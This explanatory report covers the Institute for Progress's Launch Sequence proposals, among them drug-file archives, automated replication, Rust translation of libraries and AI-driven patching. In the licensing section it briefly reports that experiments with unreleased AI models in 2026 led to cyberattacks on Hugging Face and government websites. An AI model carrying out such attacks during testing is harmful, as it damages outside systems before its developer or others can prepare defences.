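# The Launch Sequence: the Institute for Progress's collection of AI project proposals

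## What the Launch Sequence is and the argument behind it

The Launch Sequence is a collection of proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) projects, some meant to speed up science and others to strengthen security. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, D.C., commissioned and edited the collection and began publishing it in August 2025. Each proposal has named authors and describes one project that IFP thinks private companies will not build soon enough. The projects range from a database of peptides for developing antibiotics to the automated repair of insecure open-source software. IFP aimed the original proposals mainly at the US government but has since widened its audience to include philanthropists.

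The Institute for Progress (IFP) published the foreword and 15 proposals of *The Launch Sequence* (2025) on 11 August 2025, according to the collection's web page. It added a proposal on giving AI developers access to far more data on 23 September. IFP and a forum notice from the day of release, *16 Concrete, Ambitious AI Project Proposals for Science and Security* (alejoacelas, 2025), both give a total of 16 but count differently. The notice includes the foreword, while IFP leaves it out and includes the September proposal, which makes nine proposals on science and seven on security. Neither total includes projects that IFP added later, such as one on drug delivery from May 2026.

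### The Institute for Progress

Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded the Institute for Progress (IFP) in 2021, according to its staff profile *Caleb Watney*. They launched it publicly on 20 January 2022 with the essay *Progress Is a Policy Choice*, which gives IFP's mission as accelerating scientific, technological and industrial progress "while safeguarding humanity's future". IFP now works on high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure, emerging technology and metascience (the study of how science works and how best to fund and organize it).

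Its outlook comes from progress studies, a movement that the economist Tyler Cowen and the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison named in a 2019 article for *The Atlantic*. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, ran an extract as *We need a new science of progress* (2019). They defined progress as the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organizational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They wanted a field of study that would explain those advances and help speed them up. IFP, Stapp and Watney's think tank, took up the practical aim of speeding them up. It holds that public policy can both hold progress back and speed it up. A regulator can keep a new product off the market, while a research grant or a promise to buy a vaccine can lead to the creation of one.

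IFP relies on philanthropy. Its staff page, *Team*, lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation as supporters, and IFP says there that it takes no donations from corporations or foreign governments. Early money also came from the Collison brothers, Sam Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund, the grantmaker tied to his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to the EA Forum's *Institute for Progress*.

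IFP's largest grants on public record came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress*, an entry in its grants database, lists $2,215,000 in October 2021, before IFP had opened, and $9,341,660 over three years in 2023. The second grant averages $3.1 million a year, and IFP's total expenses in 2024 were about $3.6 million, according to Siviq, which compiles nonprofits' tax filings. Open Philanthropy therefore probably covered most of the budget. It has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and in July 2026 it hired Watney to run its work on US AI policy, according to its announcement, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Watney still sits on IFP's board. The announcement praises IFP's record of policy impact, but it comes from IFP's own funder.

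### The argument of the foreword

Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Tim Hwang of IFP's technology staff make the case for the collection in its foreword, *Preparing for Launch*. They begin with the benefits of AI, which they expect to come too slowly, or not at all, where existing commercial incentives are weak. Economists call it a market failure when private firms don't build something soon enough, or at all, even though its benefit to society exceeds its cost. This often happens with public goods, which people can use without paying, so sellers can't recover their costs. Firms may also underinvest in research with high risks and large upfront costs. The foreword's examples are the automated replication of published studies, treatments that nobody can patent, and basic neuroscience.

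Besides market failures, Fist and colleagues blame slow drug approval, vetoes over clean energy projects, and government computer systems that keep useful data out of reach. To fix these problems, they want the state to change how it behaves, which is partly why the collection contains plans to reform institutions as well as plans to build things.

The argument also covers the risks of AI. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own, could search for security holes in critical infrastructure day and night, and AI that speeds up medicine could help someone engineer a biological weapon. AI companies have some reason to prevent such misuse, but most of the damage would fall on other people, so a company's own interest may justify far less protection than the public needs. The Institute for Progress essay estimates that technical research on misuse and misalignment (AI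 systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) makes up around 2% of published AI papers and receives roughly $100 million a year in funding.

The two halves are connected by path dependence, the idea that early events shape which later developments are possible or easy. If defenders can use AI to find and patch software flaws before attackers can use it to exploit them, the two capabilities do much less harm than they would in the opposite order. Fist and colleagues think the order can be influenced because AI advances fastest where training data is plentiful and physical bottlenecks are few. A government could therefore bring one application forward by paying for a missing dataset, perhaps ahead of a dangerous application.

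They assign the task to the United States. They write that American private investment in AI was more than ten times that of any other country, and that the US and its allies hold the advantage across much of the AI supply chain. They support export controls to keep advanced AI from China, whose government they condemn for using it in mass surveillance, but expect these controls to give the US only a temporary lead. IFP had made a similar case in 2022, when it described the US as the only country that is big, friendly to immigrants and a liberal democracy. This supports the claim that Washington could steer AI, but it might not choose the projects IFP has in mind, which is one reason for describing them in detail.

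### Three precedents

The general strategy builds on a recent idea called defensive acceleration. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2019 that if destructive technologies became widely available, the only protection might be pervasive surveillance or a single world power. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2023 that such responses could be disastrous too. He proposed instead speeding up technologies that protect against a risk so that they arrive before the technologies that create it.

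Fist and colleagues cite three occasions on which the US shaped a technology.

- **Nuclear weapons.** President Roosevelt classified all fission research in 1942, the Manhattan Project centralized the work, and American policy later tried to stop the weapons from spreading. John F. Kennedy warned in 1960 that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. By the foreword's count, two countries developed the weapons in those four years and four more have done so since.
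- **The Human Genome Project.** Here the government accelerated a technology selectively. It paid for sequencing tools and put a vast body of genetic data in the public domain, which helped to prevent companies from taking out broad patents on raw sequences.
- **Operation Warp Speed.** During the COVID pandemic the first Trump administration combined market incentives with faster regulation to speed up mRNA vaccines. Developers produced one in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed. This is the foreword's model of defensive acceleration.

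These precedents match AI only loosely. In all three cases, officials could name what they wanted to build or contain. Warp Speed also began when the virus was already spreading, whereas a defense against AI-enabled attacks should exist before they happen. Fist and colleagues partly concede this, noting that general-purpose AI has many more uses than any of these technologies and that people can use it to speed up other technologies. They therefore expect to need a mixture of old and new strategies.

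### Four principles

The foreword's first principle is to exploit the "jagged frontier", the uneven pace at which AI improves across fields. Fist and colleagues offer three signs that a field will move early: its knowledge is easy to turn into tokens (the small units of data that a language model processes), proposed solutions are quick to check, and results are quick to put into use. Programming and parts of mathematics, chemistry and biology do well on these measures. Particle physics does badly because collecting data from accelerators is slow and expensive.

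The principle leads to different policies in cybersecurity and biosecurity. A system that can find flaws in a program helps both attackers and the program's maintainer, who can fix the flaws with a software update. For instance, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw that only attackers had known about in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for a patch. The Institute for Progress concludes in its foreword that accelerating defense may be enough in a field like this.

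Attackers have the advantage in parts of biology. Someone might use AI design tools to make a highly transmissible virus, and the worst pandemics spread faster than defenses such as flexible vaccine platforms or far-UVC (ultraviolet light for disinfecting indoor air) could be deployed. Fist and colleagues still want those defenses, but they also propose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain the ingredients of a weapon. Companies that make DNA and RNA to order would screen both the sequences and the customers.

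They are optimistic about software, but they predict that slow government procurement will hold up the automated rewriting of code in critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity looks favorable because software can be repaired quickly, but a water utility running old programs is much less able to do this than the maintainer of a popular database. They want officials to fix procurement now, before the technology is ready.

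The next principle is to count the harm done by stalled progress. For most of history, half of all children died before adulthood, until science ended that. Jacob Trefethen, a global health grantmaker, lists medical technologies that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year but will probably not exist within five years, including vaccines against malaria and adult tuberculosis. Fist and colleagues use this list to argue that the original idea of differential technology development, which ranks technologies by their effect on risk, leaves out the people who die while a useful technology is delayed. This is why the collection pairs science with security.

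Another principle concerns scientific institutions. Researchers may wait up to 20 months for a grant, and project leaders spend almost half their research time on related paperwork. The foreword argues that each month lost this way will delay more research when each scientist directs many AI systems that generate and test hypotheses. Small grants to individual professors also cannot pay for large computing clusters and permanent engineering teams. The foreword recommends block grants, which give an institution money to spend as it judges best. It also recommends that science agencies make more use of Other Transaction Authority, a legal power that lets some US agencies sign flexible agreements outside the usual rules for grants and contracts.

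Several proposals draw on a related design, the focused research organization (FRO). An FRO is a nonprofit set up to solve one defined research problem, with a full-time team, a fixed term and a budget in the tens of millions of dollars. Adam Marblestone, later an author in the collection, had worked on the idea with Sam Rodriques at the Day One Project, which produced policy memos for federal officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Progress Studies Policy Accelerator* (2022) describes a seven-week course that the Day One Project and IFP ran in early 2022, in which 18 contributors wrote such memos. The Launch Sequence uses much the same method for larger projects.

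The last principle is to adapt to uncertainty while working to reduce it, and it causes the argument some trouble.

### Choosing an order without knowing the future

IFP chose projects that met three criteria. Each had to be unlikely to happen under existing commercial incentives, possible to finish or fully set up by 2030, and more important because of rapid advances in AI. Applying these criteria requires forecasting what companies will do, how quickly the work can be done and how AI will advance.

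Yet Fist and colleagues give examples of such forecasts failing badly. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann foresaw the automation that semiconductors would bring and the danger of climate change, but in the same essay he expected cheap nuclear energy and widespread control of the climate. The transformer, the design behind nearly all leading AI models, grew out of Google's efforts to improve search and sell advertising, and the chips that train those models descend from video game hardware. Even now, researchers can predict how a model's average error will fall as they add computing power, but the specific abilities that emerge often surprise them.

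Their answer is to rely on more modest predictions. They accept that nobody could have foreseen the transformer, but think that better testing can show which abilities are close. Early signs that a new model could help make a weapon would open an "adaptation buffer", time to stockpile protective equipment or extend wastewater monitoring before many people have the same ability. In other cases they would wait. They wrote in 2025 that proving mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure would be ruinously expensive at present, but that better AI might suddenly make it affordable, so they would track the cost and prepare to act. They borrow von Neumann's hope for a long sequence of "small, correct decisions".

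This works well for projects that can start late, but less well for those with long lead times. Mapping the wiring of a mammal's brain, for example, has to begin years before anyone can measure whether it was the right choice. The second principle is a better defense of these projects, because a vaccine or a public dataset is useful in many futures, so a wrong guess about AI wastes less. Fist and colleagues also make a political case for variety. They want an AI agenda with the breadth of the CHIPS and Science Act, the US law that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing and research, which won support from both national security officials and advocates of public science.

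### The dispute over licensing

Some people who worry about AI want governments to control its development directly, for instance by requiring a license for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The Institute for Progress foreword endorses the criticism that such schemes are "brittle, top-down control". It also faults AI safety researchers for neglecting measures that would still work after dangerous capabilities had spread. It cites the calls for a pause after OpenAI released GPT-4 as an example of ignoring the downsides of delay.

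Fist and colleagues do not explain at length why licensing would be brittle. Presumably a license binds the companies that need one and protects nobody once others can train or copy an equally capable model. But the foreword supports export controls even though they will not hold forever, recommends checks on DNA orders, and treats nuclear nonproliferation as a success. A defender of licensing could similarly argue that training the most powerful models takes scarce chips that few organizations own, and that a rule that works for some years gives everyone else time to build defenses.

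Events in 2026 gave supporters of legal control a further argument. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) reports that experiments with unreleased models at AI companies that summer led to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the US. MacCarthy and Beier conclude that the law must cover development and testing as well as release, and they want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research. This differs from requiring a license for every large model, but it addresses a gap in IFP's plan. The adaptation buffer depends on companies noticing a dangerous ability in-house and giving others time to prepare. If a model does damage while its developer is still testing it, others get no time to prepare. Better-secured software would still have made the attacks harder.

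The federal government has shown little interest in such rules. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that after the incidents, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace of development, and the Trump administration rejected the idea. In the five national polls it compares, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A practical advantage of IFP's projects is that an administration can fund them without accepting that view.

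## The science proposals and what came of them

One of the nine science proposals, Caleb Watney's plan for research organizations called X-Labs, would change how the government funds science in general. The other eight address specific shortages. Four would supply data, two would pay for laboratory work, one would automatically check published research, and one would encourage AI developers to work on national priorities.

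### Buying the files of failed drugs

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application with its manufacturing plans, the results of toxicity tests in animals and the protocols for the first human trials. The company adds trial results to this file as the drug advances, and the file also includes most of its exchanges with the FDA. If the results are good enough, the same file becomes an application for approval. It follows an international format, the Common Technical Document, and is often 10,000 to 20,000 pages long.

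Ruxandra Teslo wants small companies and AI developers to be able to read such files. According to IFP, she has a PhD in genomics and helps lead an initiative on clinical trials. In *Biotech's Lost Archive*, published by IFP, she argues that large drug companies learn from their own archives, while small ones rely on consultants or trial and error. She cites a study of 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, which attributed 30–55% of large firms' advantage in approval times to familiarity with the regulatory process.

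Teslo expects AI to widen this gap. The drug company Novo Nordisk trained a model on its own past reports to draft new ones, which a company without past reports can't do. A Novo Nordisk manager says the model cut the time for a clinical study report from 12 weeks to 10 minutes. That figure may be flattering, since the PDF edition of Teslo's essay, *The Forgotten Files Project*, links to a customer case study by the database vendor MongoDB for this example.

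The files stay hidden because the law requires the FDA to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The Freedom of Information Act exempts such material from public requests for government records. Courts used to ask whether releasing it would cause a company substantial competitive harm. In 2019 the Supreme Court dropped that test and defined confidential information as whatever a company customarily keeps private and shares in the expectation of secrecy. Even files on abandoned drugs remain protected. More than 20 years after trials of an HIV drug from Hoffmann-La Roche, researchers who wanted to try it against leukemia obtained 464 pages from the FDA, but the agency had removed everything about how to make the drug.

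Many founders told Teslo that manufacturing information would be especially valuable to them. Manufacturing work takes up 13–17% of research and development spending and requires chemists with skills that small firms often lack. The head of one start-up, LumenBio, complained that the FDA expects applications in a conventional form but gives little guidance on how to fit new technologies into it.

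Changing the secrecy laws would be slow, so Teslo proposes buying the files through bankruptcy courts. Under Section 363 of the bankruptcy code, a court can approve the sale of a failed company's assets, including its regulatory files, and the FDA doesn't have to disclose anything. A fund with a few lawyers and data engineers would watch for biotech bankruptcies and bid for non-exclusive rights. The staff would remove patients' personal details and put the rest in a searchable public archive modeled on EDGAR, the database of American companies' financial filings. Developers could then train a language model to draft applications and predict the FDA's objections.

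In one recent bankruptcy, two complete files sold for $25,000 each. Teslo wants to start with 20 files for each of five kinds of drug, or 100 in all, which would cost $2.5 million at that price. Philanthropists or the federal government could pay. The estimate excludes staff, scanning and privacy checks, and its price per file comes from a single sale. Sellers might ask for more once they knew a fund was buying.

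Bankrupt companies would also be an unusual sample. Many presumably ran out of money before they applied for approval, so a model could learn more from their files about starting trials than about getting a drug onto the market. Teslo acknowledges that several hundred files would be far more useful for prediction than the first hundred.

The main objection is trade secrecy. Teslo agrees that publishing files on drugs still in development would discourage investment, so she limits the plan to failed companies. She adds that anyone with a credible plan to revive a drug could outbid the fund. But that buyer may want the manufacturing method to stay secret, and even a non-exclusive sale to a public archive would end the secrecy. A court trying to repay creditors might therefore turn the fund down.

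#### The fund of January 2026

IFP reported in its call for proposals of 23 January 2026 that a philanthropic fund based on the essay had been announced the day before and would buy files from companies. On 22 January, the software writer and podcast host Patrick McKenzie (2026) also released *We should stop burning pharma trials' lab notes, with Ruxandra Teslo*, an interview about Teslo's new Common Technical Document Project. This is probably the same venture, but Teslo described a different method, in which companies would voluntarily share the parts of their files that they did not consider trade secrets and could in return read what others had shared.

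Teslo told McKenzie that companies had responded well but that the project was at an early stage. Its next step was to get a few of them to commit. She mentioned academic and policy partners but no financial backers or purchases, and IFP's notice doesn't name any either.

Compared with waiting for bankruptcies, voluntary sharing could bring in documents on successful drugs as well as failed ones, from companies whose staff can still explain the documents. But each company would have to pay lawyers to decide which pages were safe to release, and would probably hold back manufacturing details first. Teslo said in the interview that she was most interested in how companies design trials and what the trials find. The new library may therefore lack the information that founders found hardest to get.

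Stuart Buck recommended in a 2024 memo for IFP that the FDA release redacted copies of its complete response letters, which tell a company why the agency has not approved its drug. The FDA published more than 200 of these letters in July 2025, a month before Teslo's essay came out. The trade news site BioSpace reported the release in *FDA Publishes Cache of Complete Response Letters in Bid for 'Radical Transparency'*.

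The letters fill a gap in what companies disclose. Companies announcing a rejection left out 85% of the FDA's concerns about safety and efficacy, according to an FDA finding cited by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The FDA released a second batch that September and promised to publish new letters promptly, but many in the batch were heavily redacted, according to BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters*. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) reports that specialists see value in the policy and want the agency to do more.

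A rejection letter still contains much less than a full file. A source in BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* says companies keep the minutes of their FDA meetings private because they regard their questions and the agency's feedback as "extremely proprietary". Teslo's original plan would have made these exchanges public, at least for companies that no longer had secrets to protect.

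### Peptides, private data and brain maps

Maxwell Tabarrok's *A Million-Peptide Database to Defeat Antibiotic Resistance* would create new data instead of releasing old files. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some of them kill bacteria. The Institute for Progress says the aim is to train "the AlphaFold for new antibiotics". AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was trained on a public archive of structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. Antibiotics are a standard case of market failure because doctors save new ones for infections that resist the old ones, so a valuable drug may sell poorly.

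The comparison with AlphaFold applies only to the first part of the work, finding candidate drugs. A peptide that kills bacteria in a dish may poison the patient or break down in the body. Teslo told McKenzie that clinical development, which includes human trials and dealings with regulators, accounts for about 70% of the cost of developing a drug. A database could supply better candidates, and fewer of them might fail, but each would still have to go through clinical development.

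Andrew Trask and Lacey Strahm want AI developers to be able to learn from data that its owners won't hand over. Their proposal, *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, calls for a government program modeled on ARPANET, the publicly funded computer network that preceded the internet. IFP reported in January 2026 that they were developing a technique called attribution-based control at OpenMined, a privacy software nonprofit. The technique is meant to let data owners control which of an AI system's answers may draw on their data.

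This could get around the secrecy problem in drug development. A company might let a model learn from its manufacturing records without publishing them, provided that the model's answers didn't reveal the method. The "million times" in the title may overstate the benefit, because a large share of private data is probably repetitive or irrelevant to any scientific question.

*Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne, has the least certain benefits of the four data projects. It proposes mapping a mammal's connectome, the complete wiring of its brain. The Institute for Progress presents the map as a way to solve basic problems in neuroscience, psychology and AI robustness. Payne works at E11 Bio, a focused research organization, on making such maps much cheaper.

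Neuroscientists could use a map of the brain's wiring whether or not it helped AI. To use it to help prevent misalignment, researchers would still have to work out from the wiring how a brain keeps some motives stable while it learns, and then turn that into a method for training machines. IFP acknowledged part of the difficulty in 2026, when it asked for a project to measure the electrical properties of every type of nerve cell, explaining that a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how a circuit behaves.

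### Laboratories that produce data

In materials science, AI models can suggest new compounds faster than chemists can make and test them. Charles Yang's *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* proposes closing this gap with laboratories where robots run experiments and software uses each result to choose the next experiment. Jason Kelly, the head of Ginkgo Bioworks, endorsed automated laboratories on the collection's page and predicted "permanent gains to the first mover". His company sells laboratory automation, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

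IFP noted in 2026 that most academic laboratories still depend on trainees doing tedious work by hand. A few advanced facilities would not automate that work. IFP invited proposals for cheap robots that small groups could use, partly to make research faster and more reproducible.

Ben Reinhardt's *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works* concerns a different weakness in the data. Scientists mostly publish finished results and leave out many failed attempts and much of the practical skill that made an experiment work, so the papers used to train a model contain little of this. Reinhardt wants laboratories with block grants to generate the real-world data that AI needs. Block grants suit this purpose because a laboratory that has to justify each project separately has little reason to record what went wrong.

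Journals and data repositories could collect some of the same information more cheaply. IFP has suggested that they try a "write for the AIs" standard, under which scientists would submit their lab notes, code and full experimental context in machine-readable form. This would capture only what researchers write down, whereas a dedicated laboratory could film or measure the work as it happens.

### Checking research automatically

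In *The Replication Engine*, Abel Brodeur and Bruno Barbarioli propose a shared AI system that would rerun the analysis in every paper that depends on computation before a journal publishes it. They think publishers won't build one on their own because the benefits go to science as a whole, and a physics journal has no reason to pay for tools that suit economics.

The check would begin when an author uploads a paper to a journal.

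1. One AI agent reads the paper and picks out the results that need checking.
2. Another runs the authors' code and compares the output with those results. To do this, the system first has to recreate the software setup that the authors used.
3. A third agent looks for programming mistakes and irregularities in the data.
4. A fourth makes reasonable changes to the analysis to see whether the main results still hold.

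The system then gives each part of the analysis a colored badge. Green means the new output fully agrees with the paper, amber means there are small differences the author should look at, and red means there are serious errors or gaps in the evidence that nobody can repair. Editors and authors decide what to do with the report, and readers can see it if the journal publishes the paper.

Brodeur and Barbarioli would also publish two maps of the results. One would trace how unverified claims spread through citations. The other would show groups of collaborators whose work proved unusually fragile, and that map could damage reputations if the agents made mistakes.

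The National Science Foundation (NSF) would fund a three-year pilot costing $10 million. Of this, $9 million would go to an academic or research institution with experience of large-scale replication, and $1 million would come as cloud computing credits arranged by the federal chief technology officer. The system would check 2,500 papers from 50 journals in the first year, expand to 250 journals in the second and reach 15,000 papers by the third. That is about $670 a paper, including the cost of building the system. Scientists publish some three million papers a year, so the pilot would cover a tiny fraction. After the pilot, publishers, universities and foreign partners would take over the costs.

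#### What rerunning the code can catch

Reproducing a result means repeating the original analysis on the same data, while replicating it usually means collecting new data. The proposed system would reproduce results, but much of the evidence that Brodeur and Barbarioli give for a crisis concerns replication. They cite a project in which only a third to a half of psychology studies replicated, and an estimate that unreliable preclinical research misdirects $28 billion. Rerunning the code would not reveal that a laboratory experiment fails when someone else tries it. The system is better suited to another of their examples, the spreadsheet errors that misled the debate over government debt in the early 2010s.

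*A New Hope* is an account of a large study by the Institute for Replication, which used "Replication Games", intensive events at which small teams examined papers together. It describes rerunning existing code as straightforward. The researchers found it harder to judge many papers consistently while respecting the context of each, and they worried that large-scale box-checking would become superficial. An AI system would face the same difficulty in its fourth step, since economists and physicists disagree about what counts as a reasonable change to an analysis. Brodeur and Barbarioli would have specialists set the criteria for each field.

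Other researchers have begun to test AI agents on this work. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) point to several recent projects in which agents run the code that accompanies social science papers. They test whether agents can reproduce results without the original code, by writing new code from the description in the paper. This matters for the many papers whose authors don't share their code. But it makes failures harder to interpret, because the paper may be wrong or vague, or the agent may have misunderstood it.

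Such ambiguity would be harmful under the proposal's timetable. Brodeur and Barbarioli want federal science agencies to accept the badges in grant reports from the second year and require them from the third. A scientist could then lose funding because of a system that was still being piloted, and the essay includes no procedure for appeals. A longer voluntary period would let the NSF measure how often the agents raise false alarms before anyone's grant depends on them.

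IFP wrote in January 2026 that a bill based on the proposal was being drafted for Congress. It named no sponsor or bill number, so this is evidence of interest among legislators but not of an introduced bill. By then, Brodeur and Barbarioli were building their own version at the Institute for Replication. IFP also invited new proposals for AI agents that would check the important papers in a field and select the best candidates for further replication. This is more modest than checking everything, and it would leave the final judgment to people.

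### Directing AI developers with benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. AI developers use benchmarks to compare their models, and a popular one can influence what they choose to improve. Séb Krier and Zhengdong Wang's *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* proposes using this influence through a program of challenges and evaluations tied to national priorities. The government would define the problem and let developers compete to solve it, without having to choose a research method or a company in advance.

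The approach works best where a score closely tracks the real goal. A computer can fully check a mathematical proof, but it can't establish from a test set that a new drug is safe. Developers may also build systems that do well on the test without having the underlying ability. IFP recognized these problems in its 2026 call, which asked for ways to check whether benchmarks measure what they're supposed to and to prevent gaming.

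The same document lists proposals that had gained "real-world traction" since August 2025. The list does not include Krier and Wang's proposal or those by Tabarrok, Yang and Reinhardt. These may still have been taken up, but IFP had good reason to mention successes while it was recruiting new authors.

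## The security proposals and what came of them

Of the seven security proposals, two would repair the software that hospitals, banks and power grids depend on. Three would protect AI systems or make them easier to check, one would use AI to put mathematics into a form computers can verify, and one would look for new diseases in genetic data. AI became much better at writing code, finding security flaws and proving theorems in 2026, so companies achieved some of the proposals' goals without a federal program.

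### Rewriting open-source libraries

Many serious software flaws come from the way older programming languages handle memory. A program in C or C++ sets aside a block of memory for a piece of data, but the language doesn't stop the program from reading or writing past the end. An attacker who can trigger this mistake may be able to read secrets or take over the machine. In 2014, a flaw of this kind called Heartbleed exposed keys and data on at least half a million servers. The flaw was in OpenSSL, an encryption library with five core developers. The cleanup cost an estimated $500 million or more.

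*The Great Refactor*, by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry, proposes using AI to rewrite important open-source libraries, the free packages of code that other programs reuse, in Rust, a memory-safe language. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code that breaks the language's memory rules. Programmers can bypass some of these rules by marking code as "unsafe", so a translation gets the full benefit only if it avoids such code.

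Bradley and Sastry cite an estimate that memory errors account for around 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. The estimate covers vulnerabilities, not attacks, many of which rely on deceiving people. Log4j, one of their examples of a neglected library, is written in Java, and they acknowledge that its famous flaw was not a memory error. Android is better evidence for their case, since memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of its vulnerabilities over six years.

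A focused research organization would do the work in three to five years. Its staff would rank libraries by how popular they are, how much they matter to security, how well they are maintained and how hard they are to translate. They would probably start with code that reads files, handles network traffic or performs basic system tasks. AI would translate each library, automated tests would check that the new version behaves like the old one, and Rust and security experts would review the result. The organization would then help maintainers switch and ask Linux distributions to adopt the new libraries. The target is 100 million lines of code before 2030.

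The plan leaves most of the world's C code alone, so objections to rewriting all of it don't apply. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has a program called Translating All C to Rust, which DARPA's *TRACTOR* describes as an attempt to automate translation at the quality of a skilled programmer. The program funds research into methods, including $5 million for a team from four universities, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025). Bradley and Sastry would instead apply the best existing methods and spend much of their effort on getting people to use the results.

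Their budget comes to about a dollar a line.

| Item | Cost over five years | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|
| 43 staff | $69.9 million | 70 cents |
| Grants to open-source maintainers | $10 million | 10 cents |
| Rent, insurance, travel and other overheads | $8.25 million | 8 cents |
| AI services | $5 million | 5 cents |
| Outside security testing and bug bounties | $5 million | 5 cents |
| **Total** | **$98.15 million** | **98 cents** |

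Most of the budget is for people, including 15 Rust engineers to validate translations. Each would be responsible for about 1.3 million lines a year, or more than 5,000 every working day. Nobody could read that much code carefully, so automated tests would have to catch nearly all the mistakes. The plan favors libraries that have few maintainers and thorough tests, but neglected libraries often lack thorough tests.

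Bradley and Sastry estimate savings of about $2 billion. They assume that an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, and that each flaw costs $3,000 to fix. The total also requires the original code to have roughly one vulnerability per thousand lines, which they don't state. It depends, too, on organizations installing the new versions, although they warn that critical infrastructure often runs outdated software. In the summary, they ask the government for the full $100 million, but in the detailed recommendations they ask it for $50–75 million and expect industry to contribute 30–40%.

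#### Translation in practice

IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, covered the plan. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, the magazine reported that with supervision, AI tools could reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines, and it listed finding the $100 million among the remaining challenges.

Researchers at Intel soon tried a much larger translation, of about 112,000 lines of C from a tool based on libgit2, a library for tracking changes to code (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026, *IDEAS for TRACTOR*). Their software split the program into some 4,600 pieces and gave them to an AI model in order, starting with those that others depended on. It banned unsafe code and made the model try again whenever the compiler rejected a piece. At an average of 55 cents a piece, the translation cost roughly $2,500, or a little over 2 cents a line. That is less than half of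 what Bradley and Sastry budgeted for AI.

The result compiled and one basic command ran, but others crashed immediately, partly because the model had left some functions empty. Arvinte and Cornelius had withheld the existing tests to see how hard such a translation would be to repair. It took eight hours of a person's time and another $6.50 of AI use to get the benchmark script running and make one command match the original exactly. This is encouraging, but faults could remain in the parts they didn't compare.

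They also found that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could partly relieve the shortage of tests. It wrote new ones for 68 small libraries, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. In the median library, the tests exercised 91% of the branches, the points where a program can take different paths. The new tests were as useful for guiding translation as tests written by experts. But none of these libraries had more than about 3,000 lines, and larger ones may be harder to cover.

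Meanwhile, companies have moved big projects of their own to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a port that produced 800,000 lines and would have been unaffordable before AI agents. *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (Botmonster Tech, 2026) reports that AI agents also converted 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, in 11 days. These projects suggest that Bradley and Sastry were right about the falling cost of translation, but they provide less evidence about widely used libraries that nobody wants to pay for.

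A closer match is giflib, an image library that Google's security team rewrote in Rust with AI. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the rewrite as a way to reduce memory flaws. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new version kept its speed but that such translations still need human oversight. Google had a reason to pay for the work because it uses giflib. Other large companies may do the same for neglected libraries, but they will probably start with the ones they need.

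New code can also bring new flaws. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, has replaced some of its basic commands with Rust versions, and Botmonster Tech counts 44 security advisories about its Rust tools, none of them involving memory errors. Rust therefore prevented the errors its supporters said it would, but it can't detect mistakes such as a command checking the wrong permission. A rewrite may also lose small fixes made to the original over decades, which is a good reason to concentrate on libraries with a bad record of memory errors.

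### Finding and patching flaws

In the Institute for Progress's *Operation Patchlight* (2025), AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes keeping existing code and repairing it. The paper describes a market failure in which an attacker can make millions from a single flaw, while the benefit of fixing it is spread among many users who each hope someone else will pay. The proposal would cost $2.4 billion over three years and has two parts.

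The first part, "Fix", would spend $1.4 billion on nonprofits that use AI to search important open-source code, write patches, check them and work with maintainers. AI companies would give maintainers free or cheap early access to each new generation of models. In return, the government could approve data center sites faster. The second part, "Empower", would spend $1 billion on AI tools for people who run critical infrastructure. For five years, AI companies would also provide AI use worth $1 billion a year at their own prices, which would cost them less than that to supply.

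Brundage includes the second part because a patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. According to one estimate in the essay, American hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment. An AI assistant would adapt a hospital's software so that a new patch didn't break anything, and would write the documentation. This part seems more valuable than the first, because hospitals have little money to spend on security products and start-ups prefer larger customers.

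The proposed schedule was ambitious. Brundage wanted $100 million for open-source security in the last months of 2025, but Alpha-Omega, the initiative held up as a model, had historically received only a few million dollars. A group that small couldn't easily hire enough people to check AI-written patches that quickly.

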